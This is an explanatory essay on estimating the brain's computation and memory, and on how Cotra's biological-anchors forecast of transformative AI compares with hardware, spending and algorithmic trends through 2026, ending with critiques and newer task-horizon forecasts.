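The lower figure of one operation is enough if a spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper figure includes changes in the synapse over the following milliseconds, which one earlier author estimated would take 40 operations, and a margin for anything else the simple model omits.

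Many earlier estimates assumed that each neuron spikes about 100 times a second, a rate the brain could not sustain. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate assumed 200 calculations a second for each connection. If it had assumed one, the total would have been 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the same figure as Moravec's.

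The spike rate also explains most of the gap between Carlsmith's range and the emulation roadmap's estimate of 10¹⁸. Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith counts an operation only when a spike arrives, which reduces the total by a factor of at least 1,000.

Each neuron also has to "decide" when to fire. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to recalculate this decision many times between spikes. The cost for 10¹¹ neurons depends on the model, as these examples from Carlsmith show:

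| Model of a neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with equations for electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer neural network trained to imitate one cell | 10 million every millisecond | 10²¹ |

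The last row comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, the best evidence in the report for a very high figure. They needed the seven-layer network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulation, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith gives the result limited weight because the work was unpublished at the time and a smaller network might do the same job. The network also predicted the exact timing of each spike, which the brain's tasks may not require.

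He also gives an argument against such high figures from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can process those signals before they reach the cell body, but their tree structure limits how many times they can combine them. If a neuron with 1,000 inputs adds them all up and applies one ten-operation function to the sum, it needs 1,010 operations. If ten branches each do this for 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the number of operations rises only about elevenfold. This assumes that the model updates every input at each step. If it counts inputs only when spikes arrive but recalculates every branch each millisecond, the number of operations could rise by a factor of 100 or more.

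Carlsmith expects modelling learning to take about as much computation as modelling the synapses, and he doubts that other signals, such as those from non-neuronal cells, would add much. These are among his less certain judgements, since neuroscientists disagree about how the brain learns.

The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. Earlier estimates of this kind range from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Newer retina models could give much higher figures, because some neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells use at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the retina's million output cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina, unless they can share much of the computation. Carlsmith considers this weak evidence because the networks may be inefficient and the retina may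 not be typical of the brain.

For the limit method, Carlsmith combines Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit with the brain's power of roughly 20 watts. Together they imply that the brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. (Carlsmith quotes a figure of 1.6 × 10²² from a 2016 paper by Sandberg, which uses too low a value for the minimum energy.) The weak step is converting bits to FLOP/s, because a computer might need many operations to imitate a physical process in which the brain erases few bits. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, but several experts were confident that the true requirement is below this limit.

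The communication method starts with the rate at which signals move between parts of the brain. AI Impacts estimated this rate at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals a second, counting each passage of a signal along a connection. The computers it examined performed about 1.7 billion such passages a second for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio of communication to calculation, it would be equivalent to a computer with 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But there is no clear reason why it should, and Carlsmith did not check this estimate.

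He finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. He puts the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These are his personal probabilities, and he emphasises that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Some of the experts he interviewed favour simple models that have worked and want evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of a cell and want evidence that a model can leave any of it out. Current experiments cannot show who is right.

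### How much the brain stores

Researchers usually estimate the brain's memory capacity by multiplying the number of synapses by the information each one holds. Sandberg and Bostrom cite theoretical estimates of 0.25 to 5 bits per synapse. Carlsmith cites a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues that estimated at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 synaptic strengths.

A simulation also has to record which neurons each synapse connects, which takes more space than recording the synapse's strength. John Fiala, who took part in the Oxford workshop, used 36 bits to identify each of the two neurons, 48 for the synapse and 8 for its state. That comes to 16 bytes per synapse, or 1,600 terabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses.

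The psychologist Thomas Landauer reached a far lower figure in 1986. From memory experiments, he estimated that people retain about two bits per waking second, or less than 200 megabytes over a lifetime. This figure covers what people can recall in tests and probably leaves out most of what the brain needs for seeing or walking.

The table shows the cost of each estimate at $17 per terabyte for disk (October 2025) and $1.90 per gigabit for DRAM (the average in the third quarter of 2026). The last column uses 25 cents per gigabit, a typical DRAM price before the shortage.

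| Estimate | Terabytes | Disk | DRAM, 2026 | DRAM before the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, lifetime memories | 0.0002 | under 1 cent | $3 | 40 cents |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, 1 bit each | 12.5 | $210 | $190,000 | $25,000 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, 4.7 bits each | 59 | $1,000 | $890,000 | $120,000 |
| 10¹⁵ synapses, 4.7 bits each | 590 | $10,000 | $8.9 million | $1.2 million |
| Fiala, with connections | 1,600 | $27,000 | $24 million | $3.2 million |
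| Emulation at level 4 | 8,000 | $136,000 | $122 million | $16 million |

Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy the working memory for level 4 by 2019. The memory cost at least 16 times as much even before the shortage, because memory per dollar did not keep growing tenfold every 4.8 years, as they had assumed it would. Chips that can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second cost about $11 million at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the current price of the memory, although Sandberg and Bostrom considered processing the more serious obstacle. If level 4 needs 10¹⁹ operations a second, the chips and the memory cost about the same.

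Disks are again much too slow, because reading 8,000 terabytes 1,000 times a second would require 8 × 10¹⁸ bytes a second. Sandberg and Bostrom saw that capacity was growing faster than access speed and suggested spreading an emulation over many processors, each with its own memory.

### Which uncertainty moves the date more

The effect of the brain estimate on the date follows from the present price and the doubling time:

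years until the machine costs $1,000 = doubling time × log₂(present cost ÷ $1,000)

The table starts from the average price of AI chips at the end of 2025, about $1,100 for 10¹⁴ operations a second. The shortest doubling time, 1.7 years, is Epoch AI's recent rate. Several studies of 32-bit GPU performance found a doubling time of about 2.5 years. The 3.7-year figure is close to the slow rate that Grace tentatively reported in 2017.

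| FLOP/s needed | Cost at the end of 2025 | Doubling every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $110 | already reached | already reached | already reached |
| 10¹⁴ | $1,100 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | $11,000 | 2031 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 10¹⁶ | $110,000 | 2037 | 2042 | 2051 |
| 10¹⁷ | $1.1 million | 2043 | 2051 | 2063 |

The date depends more on the brain estimate than on the hardware trend. Raising the estimate from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ delays the $1,000 machine by 17 years on the fastest trend and 37 on the slowest. Replacing the fastest trend with the slowest makes almost no difference at 10¹⁴, but adds seven years at 10¹⁵ and 20 at 10¹⁷. The hardware trend therefore matters mainly if matching the brain takes far more computing power than $1,000 already buys.

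All of these dates assume peak speed and leave out the price of the rest of the computer. At 40% of peak speed and with a server included, 10¹⁴ operations a second costs $5,300. Starting from that price adds about four years to the dates in the fastest column and about eight to those in the slowest.

The bottom row also comes close to the physical limits of conventional chips. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the best possible efficiency, a machine that performs 10¹⁷ operations a second would draw about 350 watts. Five years of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $1,500, more than the machine itself.

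The first brain-equivalent computer could cost far more than $1,000. Carlsmith pointed out that Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, already exceeded his plausible range for the brain in 2020, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. By the end of 2025, AI chips costing $1.1 million reached the top of that range at peak speed.

### Is FLOP/s the right measure?

The most practical objection is that a computer also needs enough memory and has to move data through it quickly enough. Moravec's 100 terabytes, at one byte per synapse, would fill 500 accelerators with 200 gigabytes each. If each accelerator performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, just one would meet Carlsmith's central estimate of the arithmetic needed for the brain's tasks. A buyer who had to keep all the synapses in fast memory would therefore pay for 500 times as much arithmetic as needed. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a whole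 brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

Carlsmith's estimates assume adequate memory and communication, and he warns against using the estimates to decide whether a particular computer could match a brain. A program that only matched the brain's abilities might store much less than one byte per synapse, but nobody knows how much less.

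Another objection is that the brain does not perform floating-point operations. It has no central clock, its signals are partly analogue, and it keeps memory and processing in the same place. Carlsmith replies that his method requires only that enough FLOP/s can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, whether or not the brain resembles a computer. This answers the objection if the goal is to match the brain's abilities, but it also means that no single number of FLOP/s is "equivalent" to a brain.

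Knowing a nervous system's wiring and having enough computing power have not been sufficient to reproduce its behaviour. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Even if every neuron needed the seven-layer network from Beniaguev and colleagues' study, simulating the worm's neurons would take only 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about a fiftieth of the peak speed of a $1,600 gaming card.

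## Biological anchors: from the cost of running a brain to the cost of training one

Carlsmith's range covers the computing power needed to run a program with a brain's abilities, but AI developers first have to produce that program by training it. They run a neural network on a vast number of examples and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from Carlsmith's figures for the brain.

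Running a program requires a certain number of operations per second (FLOP/s), while training it requires a total number of operations (FLOP). At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years.

### What it took to train a brain

The lifetime anchor treats those 32 years, from birth to peak productivity, as the brain's training. Cotra doubted that anyone could train a comparable system with only the lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP, because artificial systems need far more experience than people do. She estimated that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. A comparison of other technologies with their natural counterparts suggested that the human-made versions cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She chose a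 median of about 1,000 times the lifetime total, "somewhat arbitrarily", but still gave the anchor little weight because it implied a large chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for $1 billion or less, and no company with that much money had done so.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP/s), for 10¹⁶ seconds. That gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Worms account for most of the computation even today, since seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, together perform slightly less than the nematodes do.

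Her other anchors start from the size of the model:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in a second (three or four words of text, for example). Cotra centred her estimate on 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for the model's design being less efficient. *P* is the number of parameters. Networks of the time performed between one and 100 operations per parameter on each run, and from this she estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. *KP*^*α* is the number of data points the model needs, which is about 22 trillion with an exponent of 0.8, a value taken largely from experiments on language models.

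*H* is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, that is about a second. If the model has to learn how to master new skills, as people evolved to do, a single data point could last months or years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges. At 32 seconds, the logarithmic midpoint of the shortest range, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the compute required a thousandfold.

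The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets the number of parameters at 750 million, which is the number of bytes in human DNA, and the horizon at one to 32 years. Cotra was sceptical of it because nobody knew how to build a powerful network with so few parameters.

The medians and weights below come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. Its short-horizon median is about ten times the figure just calculated.

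| Anchor | Horizon | Median training cost (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | – | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | – | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | – | – | 10% |

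### From a training cost to a date

All these costs assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends.

The first was the price of hardware. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, assuming that programs run at about a third of a chip's peak speed. She expected the price to halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. She capped the trend at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which it would reach around 2078. That cap is about 100 times the FLOP that a dollar of electricity alone would buy at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the energy limit for conventional chips.

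She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She based the cap on the cost of past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

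The next table shows the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight. The calculation uses 2020 dollars. It assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed for training every 2.5 years, without limit, and that the US economy is $24 trillion in 2025 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP it buys | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
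| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³² |
| 2040 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $433 billion | 4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The lines cross in 2044. If algorithms could improve only a hundredfold in total, they would cross in 2051.

Because 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is a median, there is an even chance in 2044 that the true medium-horizon compute requirement is affordable. The anchor then contributes half its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points, to the overall probability. Cotra added up the anchors' contributions for each year and obtained about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with an even chance in 2052. The last 10% of the weight never contributes, so the total can't exceed 90%.

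These are probabilities that training would be affordable, not that anyone would have done it. Cotra thought the model overstated the probability by early dates, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and understated it by late dates, because researchers would have had decades to find other methods.

In the worked example, closing the gap by 2044 takes 26 doublings, of which cheaper hardware supplies about eight, larger budgets nine and better algorithms ten. This breakdown does not support an objection that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) recounts from the blogger Nostalgebraist, that the whole model amounted to assuming Moore's law would continue. Hardware matters more for the expensive anchors, because once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy.

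### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and brought her median estimate forward to 2040. It put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would suffice, because the resulting systems could then speed up the rest. Programming also seemed learnable with short horizons, so she gave more weight to an anchor based on scaling up language models.

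She also found that she had underestimated computing per dollar in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At her assumed rate, that equals eight years of hardware progress. Correcting the error moves the date in the worked example by only three years, from 2044 to 2041, because growing budgets and better algorithms are also closing the gap.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, however, found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, not to its 0.8th power. At the study's ratio of roughly 20 data points per parameter, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about 270 times Cotra's figure. This moves the medium-horizon date from 2044 to 2054.

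A more efficient training method delays the forecast because the model fixes the number of parameters by analogy with the brain. This is odd, since developers can still use the old method. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* drew the opposite conclusion from Chinchilla. An animal can get more data only by living longer or sensing faster, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get. A much smaller network trained on more data might then match them.

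### Hardware and training runs since 2020

Cotra's hardware forecast has held up well. In October 2025 an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour. At a third of its peak 16-bit speed, it delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 money, roughly twice her projection for that year. By March 2026 the rent had risen to $2.35, which brought the figure almost back to her trend. The corrected starting point of 2022 implies nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, about four times what a renter got. That is closer to the figure for an owner, since the average AI chip sold in late 2025 would deliver about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over three years of continuous use, excluding the cost of the server and electricity.

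Her halving time of 2.5 years means 32% more computing per dollar each year, somewhat slower than the 41% and 49% that later studies measured for AI chips. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 critique, had called the 2.5 years too optimistic and argued for later dates, but prices have so far fallen faster than she assumed.

The forecast for the size of training runs was closer still. Her assumptions implied that the largest run of 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest published estimate in September 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶. The forecast was close because two errors nearly cancelled. At October 2025 rental prices, that run would have cost about $570 million in 2020 dollars, a little over half the budget she had expected, but each dollar bought about twice as much computation as she had assumed.

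Training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP early in the 2020s. Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-4 used more the next year. The 2025 run used as much computation as 500 human lifetimes, but by then no model had produced an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This rules out the literal version of the anchor, in which machines learn as efficiently as people. Cotra's version allowed for 1,000 lifetimes or more, and she never thought the literal version likely.

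Cheaper hardware explains a minor part of this growth. If training compute grows about fivefold a year and computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, as in Epoch AI's sales data, cheaper computing accounts for a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold growth comes from higher spending, and some comes from longer training runs.

Spending can't keep growing at that rate. If it grew 3.3-fold a year from $570 million in 2025, it would reach 1% of US output around 2030. Growth in training compute would then drop from fivefold a year to little more than 1.5-fold. In 2022 Cotra expected such a slowdown in the 2040s or 2050s.

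### The error in the algorithms

Cotra's weakest assumption was about algorithmic progress, the part of the model on which she said she had spent the least time. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers could work directly on that benchmark, whereas nobody can test progress on a transformative model before one exists.

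Epoch AI later estimated that the efficiency of training algorithms triples every year. Alexander blames most of the forecast's error on this difference, and says later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as Hernandez and Brown's. He also cites a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the forecast with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected hardware, spending and algorithms together to produce growth of 3.6 times a year, but the data showed growth of 10.7 times. The 3.6 figure presumably covers the years up to 2025, since her assumptions for later years multiply to only about 2.5.

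Changing one assumption at a time in the worked example supports Alexander's diagnosis:

| Assumptions | Medium-horizon anchor affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's, as above | 2044 |
| Real training compute grows 3.6-fold a year until spending reaches the cap | 2044 |
| Algorithms triple in efficiency every year | 2032 |
| Both changes | 2030 |

Faster growth in spending alone doesn't change the date, because budgets reach the cap before 2044 either way. Faster algorithms bring the date forward by 12 years. With both changes, the final training run would cost roughly $200 billion.

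In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's work to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the even-chance date from 2053 to 2043. Crox used Epoch AI's growth rates in Davidson's model and again got 2030.

These early dates assume that algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year. By 2032 they would need to be 500,000 times as efficient as in 2020, and Cotra capped algorithmic progress to rule out extrapolations of that kind. The faster rate fits the years since 2020 better, but a few years of data aren't enough to tell how long it will last.

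Cotra also entered the price of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms as single numbers. The better of the two objections in the 2022 critique of her hardware forecast was that the final probabilities therefore left out uncertainty about both. If she had allowed for a wide range of algorithmic progress, the model would have assigned more probability to the years before 2030 than the roughly 8% it did.

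### The price of a fixed level of performance

Algorithms also reduce the cost of using a trained model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of a given result fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated what it cost to run each model through three benchmarks, which test graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair, and estimated

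ln(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) + *β*₂ × *t*

where *Y* is the share of questions the model answers correctly and *t* is time in years. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the yearly change in price for a constant score. Gundlach and colleagues kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

For these models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of such models close to the cost of the GPUs, so a fall in price mostly reflects better technology. They divided the price trend for open models by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about three a year. They attribute this to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data. They used the gap between closed and open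 models to estimate the effect of shrinking profit margins.

If computing per dollar grows by 30% to 49% a year, it accounts for only between a tenth and a quarter of the recent fall in the price of AI results, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the fall therefore doesn't show up in chip prices.

The estimates are less certain than those for hardware. The software benchmark has only 21 price points, and the decline is nearly half as fast when all models are included. The rate of decline also varies with difficulty. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The data end before GPU rents rose in 2026.

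The threefold gain also does not confirm Epoch AI's figure for training. A developer can make results cheaper to produce by training a small model to imitate a large one, but this does not lower the cost of training the large model.

The cost of running the leading models through the benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and generated more text before answering. About half of the measured progress on the science benchmark coincided with higher spending per question.

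### Does the brain say anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the most sweeping criticism in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which rejects the whole approach. The essay is an imaginary dialogue that opens in 1988 with Moravec, who predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky replies that AI will use computation differently from the brain, so knowing how much the brain uses helps little in predicting how much AI will need. He compares the argument to noting that a brain runs on 20 watts and concluding that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

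He also expected researchers to find better methods than training ever larger networks. If the known methods would succeed only around 2050, people had decades to discover something faster. He therefore concluded that Cotra's dates were too late, though he treated this as separate from his claim that the anchors were uninformative.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had explained Cotra's method for general readers in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. He replied that Yudkowsky had misread the method as a prediction of how transformative AI would be developed. Karnofsky considered the model more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. Training one enormous network is a brute-force method, so if it becomes affordable by a certain year, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward.

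Yudkowsky anticipates this defence in his dialogue. An upper bound holds only if the brute-force method works with the stated amount of compute. If nobody knows how to build such a system, the compute needed could exceed the estimate by more than the margin Cotra allowed, which was a factor of ten over the brain's own speed.

Cotra disagreed with him about how progress would come. She expected programs to take over more and more of a researcher's work, perhaps quickly, but without a moment when everything "snaps into place". She did not expect researchers to stumble on a core of intelligence that would make systems suddenly general.

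On this last question, the evidence since 2020 favours Cotra. Alexander notes that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends in computing and efficiency. But he says Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than hers. Karnofsky's reading also still holds, since forecasts have moved earlier, although a bound that turns out to be decades too late is not very informative.

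The more exotic anchors affect the forecast less than the debate about them suggests. Alexander reports that using only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the anchors that require the least and the most compute offset each other. The worked example is consistent with this, since that anchor alone gives a date between 2044 and 2051, compared with 2052 for the full model.

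Alexander is less convincing when he rules out the shortest horizon on the grounds that existing models already handle tasks that take people hours. Cotra's horizon is the length of one data point in training, not of the tasks a trained model can do. Developers trained these models largely to predict the next word, which has a horizon of about a second. If the models can nevertheless do tasks that take people hours, long tasks may not require long-horizon training, and the anchors that require less training compute become more plausible.

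### What forecasters use now

Recent forecasts start from the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them tasks with known human completion times and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Forecasters extrapolate this length, called the time horizon, to the point at which they think AI could take over research.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every 170 days, and concludes that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Four years is 8.6 doublings, or a factor of about 390. If a month means 167 hours of work, the calculation starts from tasks that take 26 minutes.

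The AI Futures Model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a system so capable that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version of the model used METR's measurements to set the effective compute (training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) that such a system requires. Like Cotra's model, it sets a required amount of computation and projects when that amount will be available, but it bases the requirement on observed AI performance instead of the brain.

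This makes the threshold much less uncertain. If the necessary tasks last a year rather than a month, the date comes 3.6 doublings later, or about 20 months at Redwood Research's rate. Cotra's horizons ranged over nine orders of magnitude, which moves the date by several decades in the worked example. But forecasters have to assume that the trend will continue to tasks far longer than those METR used to establish it, and that a model able to complete them in a test could also do a researcher's job.
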